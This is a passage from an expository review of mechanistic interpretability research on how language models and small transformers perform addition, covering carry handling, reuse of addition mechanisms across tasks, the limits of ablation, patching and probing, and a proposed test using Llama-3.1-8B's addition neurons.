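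Neither explanation covers every error. Levy and Geva found that when Llama 3 8B added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, they give 823 and 633 as more typical mistakes than 831 or 834. A carry that is too small by 1 would explain 823. The hundreds digits alone add up to 7, so no carry can explain 633, which would require an error in adding or reading those digits.

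### Do the same neurons handle the carry?

These results mostly concern the models' answers and the information in their vectors, so they don't show whether the neurons that add two numbers also add three or more. Wen and colleagues say they haven't located the circuit that does the calculation. When they probed the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers in Qwen3-4B, the carry became readable in sharper steps in the attention outputs, and the MLP outputs mostly followed. Some of the carrying may therefore happen outside the neurons.

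A later version of the lookahead study includes an experiment on neurons, but only with two-number sums. Baeumel and colleagues took the neurons in layers 28 to 31 of Gemma-2-9B that their study of digit circuits had assigned to the tens digit. They copied these neurons' activations from sums such as 347 + 482, where the tens column produces a carry, into sums such as 347 + 231 = 578, where it doesn't. On average, the probability of the original hundreds digit (here 5) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next digit up (here 6) rose by 48.8. The tens neurons therefore influence the carry as well as the tens digit.

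The same experiment on three numbers would test whether these neurons generalise. With two numbers, the carry never exceeds 1, but in 181 + 172 + 191 = 544 the tens column produces a carry of 2. Researchers could copy the tens neurons' activations from this sum into 111 + 112 + 121 = 344. If the hundreds digit changed from 3 to 5, the neurons would be able to pass on a larger carry than any two-number sum requires. If it changed only to 4, they might only handle the carries that occur with two numbers.

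## Do small trained networks reuse one addition mechanism inside larger tasks?

Researchers who train a small network know every kind of example it has seen. They can hold back chosen combinations, such as every problem that adds 1 and 3, and test the network on them afterwards. The network may also be small enough for them to trace the whole calculation, rather than just the part done by a few selected neurons. Such experiments can show whether a transformer is able to reuse an addition mechanism, and under what conditions, but not that a pretrained model such as Llama does so.

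### Fetching a number and then adding it

*Assign and Add* provides the clearest case of reuse. Its network has two layers with one attention head each, and a single MLP of 512 neurons in the second layer. The network reads problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", in which neither, one or both of the numbers to add may be variables. All sums are modulo 59, so 42 + 19 gives 2, the remainder after dividing 61 by 59.

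The researchers held back about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from training, in every form. If they held back 1 and 3, for example, training included neither 1 + 3 nor c + 3 when c was 1. They also kept some variables out of one of the two positions in the sum. After training, the network scored 99.4% on the held-back pairs and 99.6% on the held-back positions.

For "b = 17, b + 19 =", the calculation runs as follows:

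1. In layer 1, the position of "17" reads the variable just before it and picks up a label for b.
2. Also in layer 1, the "=" reads the two positions in the sum, so it picks up a label for b as well.
3. In layer 2, the "=" attends to the number whose label matches, 17, and to the 19 in the sum.
4. The MLP receives a combination of 17 and 19 and produces 36.

Attention therefore fetches the values, and the MLP adds them. To check whether the MLP does the same thing with and without a variable, the researchers compared its input vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was high for matched problems, such as "b = 3, b + 4" and "3 + 4", and much lower for mismatched problems, which add different numbers. This vector is the neurons' only input, so matched problems should produce nearly the same activations across all 512 neurons.

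The incoming vector was also almost exactly the sum of two contributions from layer 2's attention, one for each number. The researchers then discarded the rest of the network and fed these sums directly into the MLP for all 3,481 pairs. Its output was correct for 99.94% of them, or all but about two.

The neurons inside the MLP respond in waves, like those that other researchers have found in pretrained models. Before the activation function, a neuron's input for the numbers n and m closely matches

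cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where k sets how fast the wave repeats, and α and β shift it. The neuron that the researchers plot has k = 11. Adding two waves isn't enough to add two numbers, because the result has to depend on n + m. But squaring a sum of two cosines produces the term 2 cos x cos y, which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y), and the first part depends on the sum. The researchers use squaring in their theoretical version of the MLP. A curved activation function can therefore supply the multiplication of angles that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J.

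This is good evidence that the neurons do the same job in both kinds of problem, rather than just being active in both. But the design made reuse likely, because the network had only one MLP and so no other layer in which to learn a second way of adding. The larger task is also easier than 3 + 4 × 5, because the network only has to find the 17 in the prompt rather than calculate it.

### Which part does the network learn first?

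The network learned to add plain numbers within about 5,000 training steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, its accuracy on problems with variables rose sharply as the labels and the matching in layer 2 formed. Until about step 15,000, the network still failed on sums with the variable b in a position it hadn't seen. The MLP could already add the numbers, but the network failed because its attention read b less strongly than other variables and so didn't fetch its value. A second training run was similar, though a different variable caused the late failures.

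A theoretical analysis in *Assign and Add* suggests why the network built on the existing adder. The paper proves that, in a simplified model that can already add plain numbers, one training step of the right size on single-variable problems is enough to create the label matching. Attending to the correct number immediately improves the answer because the MLP can already use that number in the addition.

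Reuse also depended on the training data. The network needed to train on at least a quarter of all number pairs to generalise to the others. It needed roughly one sum of two variables for every five sums of plain numbers to handle every two-variable sum.

Other small transformers don't learn the simple part first. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The transformers learned the highest digit first and the units last, the reverse of how people add, even when they had to write the answer backwards. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, accuracy on the lower digits stayed near chance. In a sorting task, where several skills developed at once, the transformers sometimes mixed the digits of two numbers.

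Zhao and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't rule out a shared mechanism for adding digits. They do show that a network needn't learn the parts of a calculation in the order that would make reuse easy. The plain sums in *Assign and Add* were complete training examples, unlike the single columns of a longer sum.

### Networks that learned addition twice

Earlier work on other kinds of network found much less reuse. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, distinguished specialisation, where a network uses different parts for different functions, from reuse, where the same part performs the same function wherever that function occurs. They trained a network, froze it, and searched for the smallest set of individual weights (the connections between neurons) that could still do one task. They also tested the network with that set removed.

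To test reuse, the researchers gave a network four numbers, a, b, c and d, and trained it to output both a + b and c + d, modulo 100. One addition mechanism could compute both sums, but each pair had its own input and output neurons. They tested an ordinary feedforward network, which they ran on one pair at a time, and an LSTM, which applies the same weights at every time step. Random guessing would get a sum right 1% of the time.

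| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those selected for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those selected for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Only those selected for c + d | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except those selected for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Removing the set of weights for a + b hardly damaged c + d, so the networks had learned addition separately for each pair. The result was much the same when the LSTM received one pair at a time and could have used the same weights for both.

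The method can detect sharing when it exists. When the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers, they found almost complete sharing. It is harder to interpret why accuracy on both pairs stayed around 90% when they removed only the selected hidden weights and left the input and output layers whole. The hidden layers seem to contain several subnetworks that can add, and the selected one is not essential.

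In a separate experiment, networks had to add or multiply two numbers, modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. This is a test of specialisation:

| Weights removed from the feedforward network | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Those selected for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Those selected for multiplication | 20% | 17% |

Removing the addition weights damaged addition far more than multiplication, but removing the multiplication weights damaged both. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights, so they probably included many that addition needed. In the LSTM, removing either set reduced both operations to 6% or less. The networks were therefore partly specialised, and they shared more between two different operations than between two identical additions.

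Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. They attribute this to the same weights having to both move numbers to the right place and calculate with them, and to the difficulty of training networks to move a number without changing its form. In *Assign and Add*, attention solves this problem by delivering both numbers to the "=" in the same form, wherever they came from.

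But attention didn't guarantee reuse. The researchers also trained small transformers on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems, including addition and subtraction, then kept only the weights needed for the easy ones. Accuracy on the hard problems fell in all five types of task. They infer that the networks used extra weights for the hard problems, even though these follow the same rules as the easy ones. For addition, this is weaker evidence than the double-addition test, because hard problems can have longer numbers, which may need extra weights even if the core mechanism is shared.

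In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied a similar method to tasks that combine two rules, such as finding pictures in which one shape is both inside another and touching it. Many networks handled the rules in separate subnetworks, so removing the subnetwork for one rule mostly left performance on the other intact. Pretraining made this separation more consistent in a small language model, BERT-Small, but not in image networks. The separation is evidence of specialisation, but they didn't test whether a subnetwork performs the same function in a different task, and none of their tasks involved arithmetic.

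### From addition to subtraction

A network can also start with an addition mechanism copied from another network. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) trained small transformers to add with above 99.999% accuracy, copied the weights into larger transformers, and trained the larger ones on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The paper analyses "nodes", each an attention head or a whole MLP layer at one token position.

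One of the resulting models used 96 nodes, including 48 from the original addition model. Of those 48, it used 42 for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for subtractions with a negative answer, so at least 34 served both addition and positive subtraction. Some heads that had added pairs of digits now also subtracted them. The researchers suggest that such a head outputs the results for every kind of question. In their account, another head reads the operator and the sign of the answer, and an MLP then selects the right result.

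Most of these models again became highly accurate. Accuracy was lower when the researchers restored the copied parts to their original weights every 100 steps. So subtraction benefited from the addition mechanism, but the mechanism had to change. The network also started with a finished adder, and every question contained a single operation.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which frozen parts of a transformer trained on modular multiplication were transferred to another transformer and helped it learn ab + b and ab − b sooner. Each expression has two operations, but ab + b equals (a + 1) × b, so the network might need only one multiplication, with no separate addition step.

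### Feeding one result into the next operation

To evaluate an expression such as 3 + 4 × 5, a network has to calculate an intermediate result and then use it. In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) looked for such results in two transformers, with 44 and 49 million parameters, trained on a large set of school-style mathematics problems. They reasoned that if the vector at a "+" holds the sum of its operands, problems with similar sums should have similar vectors there.

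Across six forms of expression, the distance between two vectors at an operator correlated at about 0.31 with the difference between that operator's results. The correlation with the results of other operators in the same expression was lower, at 0.12 in one model and 0.17 in the other. For expressions of the form a + b × c, the vectors at the "×" correlated with the product at only 0.13 in one model and 0.25 in the other.

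This fits the idea that the networks evaluate each part separately, but a vector that held only one operand would also produce some correlation, because larger operands usually give larger sums. Russin and colleagues didn't test whether changing the vectors changed the answer. Unlike Llama, their transformers could also read the question in both directions, so the "+" in 3 + 4 × 5 had access to the 4 × 5 after it.

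Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, tested whether a transformer can apply familiar functions in new combinations. Each function replaced every symbol in a short string according to a fixed table. The functions were combined in chains of five slots. Each slot could apply one of four functions or leave the string unchanged, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

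When the transformer wrote out the string after every step, training on 30 to 100 chains of functions was enough for it to perform nearly all 3,125, but training on the functions one at a time was not. When it had to give the final string directly, it failed to generalise even after training on 2,000 chains. A single-layer transformer could also generalise when it wrote out the steps. Its attention picked out the next function and the current symbol, and the same MLP applied the function at every step.

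Ramesh and colleagues point out that when a model doesn't write out its steps, a function that can come before or after another may need copies in several layers. But this can't fully explain the failure, because each function in that experiment always occupied the same slot, so one copy in the right layer would have been enough. They prove that a transformer with enough layers could solve the task directly, but ordinary training didn't produce that solution.

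Another way to avoid copies is to run the same layer repeatedly. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a one-layer transformer with 924 parameters in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* to evaluate fully bracketed expressions with + and ×, modulo 10. On each run, the layer finds the innermost brackets, and its MLP replaces each bracketed expression with its value. For ((2 + 3) × 4), the first run leaves (5 × 4) and the second gives 0, the last digit of 20.

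Ito and colleagues trained their network only on expressions with one or two levels of brackets. From all ten random starting points, it then correctly answered every test problem with 3 to 30 levels. Standard transformers that also repeated one layer scored 10% to 23% at three levels and 5% or less at ten, where guessing would give 10%. Only one in five of these had learned the training problems well enough to include, so the comparison for arithmetic uses few networks. Still, repeating a layer was evidently not enough. The successful network also had a built-in procedure for counting brackets, which prevented it from mixing numbers from different parts of the expression. The results therefore show that reuse can help a network generalise to deeper brackets, but not that networks discover reuse unaided.

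### Do the same conditions hold in pretrained models?

In these experiments, reuse worked when the numbers reached the adder in a familiar form. Llama meets this condition at least some of the time. Its attention heads bring the operands of a sum to the "=", and the 28 neurons in layer 18 can add 8 when the prompt says "August". None of the tasks required the model to add a number it had obtained by multiplying, so the evidence doesn't fully support the description of these neurons in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) as the place where Llama-3.1-8B performs "all kinds of additions".

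The matched comparison from *Assign and Add* would be a good test of this. Researchers could check whether the input to layer 18's MLP for 3 + 4 × 5 is more similar to the input for 3 + 20 than to the input for 3 + 4. They would have to compare only the directions that the 28 neurons read, because the full vector in a language model also carries information unrelated to the sum.

The order of the layers is a greater obstacle. In 3 + 4 × 5, the neurons in layer 18 can add 20 only if earlier layers have already calculated 4 × 5. Writing out the steps removes this limit, and Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes reuse much easier to learn. The small networks therefore give more reason to expect reuse when Llama writes "3 + 20 =" as a step than when it answers 3 + 4 × 5 directly.

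Training data probably matter too, but thresholds from small networks, such as one two-variable sum for every five plain ones, apply only to the network and task they came from.

Spare capacity could make reuse less likely. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks that differed only in how they scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits. The network mostly used new weights for each task, and shared old ones only when few free weights remained. Llama-3-8B has nearly 460,000 neurons, compared with 512 in *Assign and Add*, so it has far more room for separate mechanisms. Yet Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size, uses the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours, so spare capacity doesn't prevent sharing in a pretrained model.

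## What can ablation, patching and probing show about compositional generalisation?

A researcher could find that a model's addition neurons are active on 3 + 4 × 5, that removing them makes the answer wrong, and that changing their activations changes the answer, and still not know whether those neurons add 3 to 20. Each kind of evidence has its own limit, and these limits are harder to avoid when an expression has several operations.

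| Evidence | Strongest conclusion it allows | How it can mislead on 3 + 4 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The neurons respond to something in the expression | They may respond to the visible 3 and 4 |
| Overlap of selected sets | By one measure, many of the same neurons matter for both kinds of prompt | They may add in a plain sum but help to multiply here |
| Ablation | The answer depends on the neurons' contribution | The lost step may be 4 × 5, not the addition |
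| Patching | Later layers can use the copied activations to produce a predicted answer | The patch may hand over a finished answer |
| Probing | The activations contain information about a quantity | The probe may estimate 20 from the 4 and the 5 |

### Neurons with several roles

Activation and overlap are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to more than one thing. On symbolic prompts, Naganna and colleagues' 784 shared addition neurons had 2,304 labels for numerical patterns, or about three each. In a longer expression, a neuron with several patterns could respond to an operand such as 3 or to the size of the result, and its activation alone wouldn't show which one it was responding to.

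Ablation results are harder to interpret when some neurons are used for both addition and multiplication. Suppose removing the addition neurons lowers accuracy on a × b by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. If accuracy on a + b × c also falls by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, damage to multiplication could explain the whole loss. Only a fall of more than a quarter would suggest that the addition step was also damaged.

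Overlap also depends on where researchers set the cut-off for including a component in a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined attention heads and whole MLPs. Moving the cut-off one step up or down changed the size of the selected circuit by a factor of about two to three, but changed how well the circuits transferred to other inputs by at most 5.5 percentage points.

The lists also varied when the researchers repeated the selection on new samples of the same kind of input. A low overlap between the neurons for a + b and those for a + b × c is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the overlap between selections from two different samples of a + b. A simpler solution is to select the neurons once, on plain sums, and test that list on everything else.

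### When ablation changes the calculation

Ablation can underestimate a neuron's role because other units may compensate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes earlier work on the "Hydra effect", in which backup attention heads increased their contribution after researchers removed important ones. Suppose the addition neurons normally add 6 to the logit of 23, and later heads add an extra 5 when those neurons are ablated. Ablation would then lower the logit by only 1.

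Researchers can check whether later components compensate for the ablated neurons by holding those components at their original outputs during the ablation. If the answer's logit falls much further than it did when they could change, the neurons were contributing and the later components had compensated for their loss.

The replacement value also matters. Setting a neuron to zero doesn't always switch it off. One of the two parity neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B always has a negative activation, so it is never normally zero. An average from plain sums may also be unusual in a longer expression, so the averages for a + b × c should come from other expressions of that form.

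*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) provides a clear example of ablation creating new behaviour. The researchers tested a well-known circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had concluded that the circuit finds the repeated name, John, and outputs the other name. Nainani and colleagues repeated both names in the prompt, so the circuit's method should have failed.

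Instead, the circuit did better than the full model on two types of altered prompt, with faithfulness of 1.285 and 2.586, where 1 would mean that it matched the model. The researchers traced this to "S2 Hacking", in which ablating everything outside the circuit makes the circuit favour the second mention of the subject's name. The isolated circuit's success didn't show how the full model solved the altered prompts.

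The researchers also looked for new circuits on the altered prompts. These contained all the original heads and shared 92% and 85% of the connections, so the circuit's parts generalised well even though the usual description of how it works did not. The same could happen with addition neurons, which might remain important in 3 + 4 × 5 while doing something other than adding two numbers.

Keeping only the addition neurons on a mixed expression carries the same risk, since setting the other neurons to their average values could remove signals that normally compete with them. A high average score can also hide individual failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The circuit for indirect objects, which Nainani and colleagues studied, sometimes failed even on ordinary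 examples of its own task. Researchers should therefore compare the reduced model's answer with the full model's on each expression, including those that the full model gets wrong.

A sufficiency test can also keep more of the model than it is meant to test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Similarly, an arithmetic test that keeps a whole MLP because it contains addition neurons also keeps any multiplication neurons in it.

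### Prompts the model already gets right

Many researchers keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, because they want to explain successful calculations. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues discarded almost half of their expressions for this reason, and Naganna and colleagues used only correct answers to select neurons.

Keeping only the mixed expressions that a model answers correctly can favour prompts on which the wrong method works. In 3 + 4 × 1, neurons that just add 3 and 4 will promote the right answer, 7. If all three operands range from 1 to 9, one in nine expressions of the form a + b × c ends in "× 1". If a model answers half of all the expressions correctly, including every one of these, they make up two ninths of its correct answers, twice their original share.

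The filter also discards wrong answers that could be useful. If a model adding 3 to 4 × 5 miscalculates the product as 25 and answers 28, its addition neurons may have correctly added 3 and 25. Researchers could look for such cases by copying the neurons' activations into a plain addition problem and checking the answer, much as Feucht and colleagues did with wrongly answered questions about months.

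It makes sense to report correct and incorrect answers separately, because a patch that should change the answer from 23 to 29 is hard to interpret if the model wouldn't have answered 23 without the patch.

### Probes trained on plain sums

A new probe trained on mixed expressions can learn its own way of estimating a result, which is easy when the operands are small. Even a perfect score can reflect simple cues, as with Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues' precedence probe.

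A stricter method is to train the probe on a + b and apply it unchanged to 3 + 4 × 5. If it outputs 23, the model stores the result of the longer expression in much the same form as a plain sum. If it outputs 7, the activations probably reflect the 3 and 4 in the prompt. Neither result identifies the neurons that did the calculation, because the activations combine the outputs of all the earlier layers.

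Feucht and colleagues used probes trained on plain sums to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. Changing the answer on a task the probe was not trained on is much better evidence than only decoding a number from the model's activations. Researchers could apply the same steering to mixed expressions, but this too would show only that later layers use the number.

### Could any algorithm fit the network?

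Many patching experiments rely on the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if researchers can match parts of its internal state to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. For 3 + 4 × 5, one variable might be the product, 20. If researchers change the matching part of the network to represent 30 instead, the network should answer 33.

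The matching rule, or map, can be simple or complicated. Distributed alignment search normally uses a linear map, which picks out a set of directions and can't do complicated calculations of its own.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

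One way to calculate 3 + 4 × 5 is to multiply 4 by 5 and add 3. Another is to start at 3 and add 5 four times, giving 8, 13, 18 and 23. If a network gets the right answers, an unrestricted map could match it perfectly to either method, so a perfect match would not show which one the network uses.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. They trained non-linear maps on language models that still had random weights and couldn't do the task, a version of the indirect-object task. Swapping the matched parts still produced the predicted answer 100% of the time. Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters only once the model had finished training.

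With the complicated maps, however, the match did not hold when the test sentences used names that weren't in the maps' training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore think that generalisation should be central to such analyses, though they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

They also mention an earlier dispute over whether these methods can produce "interpretability illusions", and a concern that the methods may add information instead of revealing what the network already uses. In a mixed expression, for example, a powerful map could itself calculate 20 from the 4 and the 5.

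Defenders of causal abstraction accept the proof but draw a different conclusion. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a complicated match can accurately describe how to control a network without explaining it well. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs researchers haven't examined. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

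Other evidence favours the simpler methods. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that distributed alignment search was the best of the methods it compared at locating variables, and that features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. According to *MIB*, these results increase confidence that the field has made real progress.

Both sides therefore give researchers a reason to test a map on new inputs. For addition neurons, researchers would find the directions and neurons on a + b, then use them on a + b × c without further training. The same procedure should fail on a model with random weights. If it succeeds there, the result comes from the map rather than from anything the model has learned.

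### Copying 9 + 20 into 3 + 4 × 5

A single patch shows both the value of this approach and its main weakness. Suppose the addition neurons in layer 18 really do add 3 to the product. Researchers could then replace the 3 with a 9 while leaving the 20 as it is:

1. Run the model on "9 + 20 =" and save the addition neurons' activations at the "=".
2. Run it on "3 + 4 × 5 =" and insert the saved activations at the "=".
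3. Measure how far the prediction moves from 23 towards 29.

The patch may not change the answer, because other neurons still carry information about 23. Suppose that in the ordinary run the logit for 23 is 18 and the logit for 29 is 11, and the patch changes them to 15 and 14. The model still answers 23, but the gap between the two logits has shrunk from 7 to 1.

To judge whether that is a large effect, researchers should also copy the same neurons from "9 + 4 × 5 =", which differs from the target only in its first number. *How to Think About Activation Patching* points out that a model uses many circuits on any input, and nearly identical prompts keep most of these the same. If this closer patch changed the lead by 8, the patch from 9 + 20, which changed it by 6, would have produced 75% of the possible effect. If the closer patch worked but the patch from the plain sum had no effect, the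 neurons would matter for the longer expression but represent its numbers differently from those in the plain sum.

A change from 23 to 29 also tests only some of the neurons. Both numbers are odd and in the twenties, so neurons that track parity or the approximate size of the result would hardly change. Copying from 8 + 20 = 28 would test parity, and copying from 53 + 20 = 73 would test the tens digit.

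The bigger problem is that neurons can pass this test without doing any addition. Suppose other neurons calculate 23 before layer 18, and the "addition neurons" only pass the result on to later layers. On 9 + 20, they hold 29. Copying those activations into the original run makes them pass on 29 instead of 23, just as it would if they had done the addition.

Neurons that play no part in computing 3 + 4 × 5 could still pass a patching test, because the patch gives them activations they wouldn't normally have on that problem, and later layers may process those activations in the usual way.

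### Telling addition from a finished result

Researchers could reverse the patch to find out what the neurons do on their own. They would take the neurons' activations from an ordinary run of 3 + 4 × 5 and insert them into a run of a plain sum, such as 30 + 12. If the model's answer moved from 42 towards 23, that would mean the neurons already carry the result of the longer expression. A move towards 7 would suggest that they had just added the 3 and 4 in the prompt.

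Changing neurons' outputs rules out neurons that play no part, but it doesn't distinguish neurons that add from neurons that pass on a finished result. To do that, researchers have to change the neurons' inputs. For example, they could replace the part of the residual stream that carries the 3 with one that carries a 9 just before layer 18's MLP. Only the addition neurons would receive the changed vector, and they would then calculate their own activations from it.

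| Control | Neurons add 3 and 20 | Neurons pass on a finished 23 | Neurons play no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy their activations from 9 + 20 | Moves towards 29 | Moves towards 29 | May move towards 29 |
| Copy their activations from 3 + 4 × 5 into 30 + 12 | Moves towards 23 | Moves towards 23 | No particular number |
| Change the 3 they receive to a 9 | Moves towards 29 | Stays at 23 | Stays at 23 |

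The last control needs a baseline from plain sums. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, swapping one input just before layer 18's MLP worked very well on months, weekdays and hours, but only about 60% of the time on plain sums. The model may already have partly combined the two numbers by that point. A 55% success rate on mixed expressions would therefore be close to the best researchers could expect.

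Each Llama neuron multiplies two readings, which offer another clue to whether it helps compute a sum. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for the starting point and the other for the offset. A neuron that only passes on a finished sum wouldn't need to read the two numbers separately. The evidence is less clear on plain sums, where both readings in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers. For 3 + 4 × 5, researchers could vary the 3 and the product separately and check whether one reading responds to the 3 and the other to the product.

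Pairs of expressions with the same answer can also help show whether a neuron responds to the numbers being added or only to their sum. One of Llama's parity neurons is active when the model adds two even numbers, but not when it adds two odd ones, although both sums are even. The expressions 4 + 3 × 6 and 7 + 3 × 5 both equal 22, but the first adds 4 and 18 and the second adds 7 and 15. If the neuron behaves as it does in simple addition, it should be active only on the first. A neuron that encoded only the result would respond in the same way to both. However, the same response to both wouldn't rule out a role in the addition, because a group of neurons could add correctly and still have the same activations for every pair of numbers with the same sum.

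### A decisive test

A full test would combine these controls with ablation. Llama-3.1-8B is a natural choice because researchers already know a small set of its addition neurons. The test would have five steps:

1. **Select the neurons.** Choose addition neurons on a + b and use the same method to choose multiplication neurons on a × b. Neurons on both lists form a third group. The lists then stay fixed.
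2. **Choose the expressions.** Use new examples of a + b, a × b, a + b + c, a + b × c and (a + b) × c. For the mixed expressions, exclude those in which a shortcut gives the right answer, such as 3 + 4 × 1.
3. **Remove each group.** Replace its activations with averages from the same type of expression, with and without holding later components fixed. As a control, remove random neurons from the same layers with similar typical activations.
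4. **Patch.** Copy activations in both directions, then change the numbers that the neurons receive. Repeat this with the multiplication and random neurons.
5. **Check the method.** Apply it to small networks whose structure researchers already know.

For the last step, the network in *Assign and Add* uses one shared addition mechanism, while Csordás and colleagues' networks learned two separate ones. A method that can't distinguish these cases wouldn't be reliable in Llama. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* included a similar check. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and used ablation to confirm that six of them relied on different components for each rule. Their comparison method detected the difference in those six.

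Patching the multiplication neurons should have a different effect from patching the addition neurons. If the model reuses both sets in 3 + 4 × 5, copying the multiplication neurons' activations from 5 × 6 should replace the 20 with a 30 and move the answer towards 33. This can work only if those neurons act before the addition. Patching random neurons should move the answer towards neither 29 nor 33.

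The main results to expect from the addition neurons are:

| Test | Reuse | Separate neurons for each expression type | Joint computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove them on a + b | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss |
| Remove them on a × b | Little loss | Little loss | Little loss |
| Remove them on a + b + c | Large loss | Little loss | Large or small loss |
| Remove them on a + b × c or (a + b) × c | Much larger loss than on a × b | Little loss | Large or small loss |
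| Copy them from 3 + 4 × 5 into a plain sum | Moves towards 23 | No particular number | No particular number, or 23 if they pass on the answer |
| Copy them from (3 + 4) × 5 into a plain sum | Moves towards 7 | No particular number | No particular number, or 35 if they pass on the answer |
| In 3 + 4 × 5, change the 3 they receive to a 9 | Moves towards 29 | Stays at 23 | No consistent move towards 29 |
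| In 3 + 4 × 5, change the product from 20 to 30 | Moves towards 33 through these neurons | Moves towards 33 through other neurons | No separate product to change |

The two mixed forms are useful together because the sum is the final answer in one and an intermediate result in the other. In (3 + 4) × 5, neurons that add should represent 7, while neurons that only pass on the answer should represent 35. The form a + b + c is a weaker test because the model could add all three numbers at once.

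Ablation alone can't identify joint computation, since the addition neurons might or might not belong to the group that responds to all three numbers. The most useful evidence is whether the model represents the product separately. Researchers could train a linear map to find the product on some pairs of factors and test it on others. If the product is represented separately in 4 × 5 + 3, replacing its 20 with the 20 from 2 × 10 should leave the answer at 23, while replacing it with the 30 from 5 × 6 should change the answer to 33. Failure to find a product would be weaker evidence than success, because the model might store it in a form that a linear map can't detect.

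Researchers could also test whether the addition and multiplication neurons are together sufficient for a + b × c. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) asked whether subnetworks for simple string-editing operations can be combined to perform more complex ones. The equivalent test would leave both sets of neurons intact and set the other neurons in the same layers to their average activations. If the model reuses both sets, it should do much better with both than with one set plus random neurons equal in number to the other.

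A model may memorise the answers to common expressions, such as 2 + 2 × 2, and calculate less familiar ones step by step. An average move of 50% towards the predicted answer could mean a partial effect on every prompt or a complete effect on half of them, so researchers should report results for individual prompts.

They would also need to repeat the test at other layers and token positions before concluding that the model uses separate neurons, because the addition may not happen in layer 18 at the "=".
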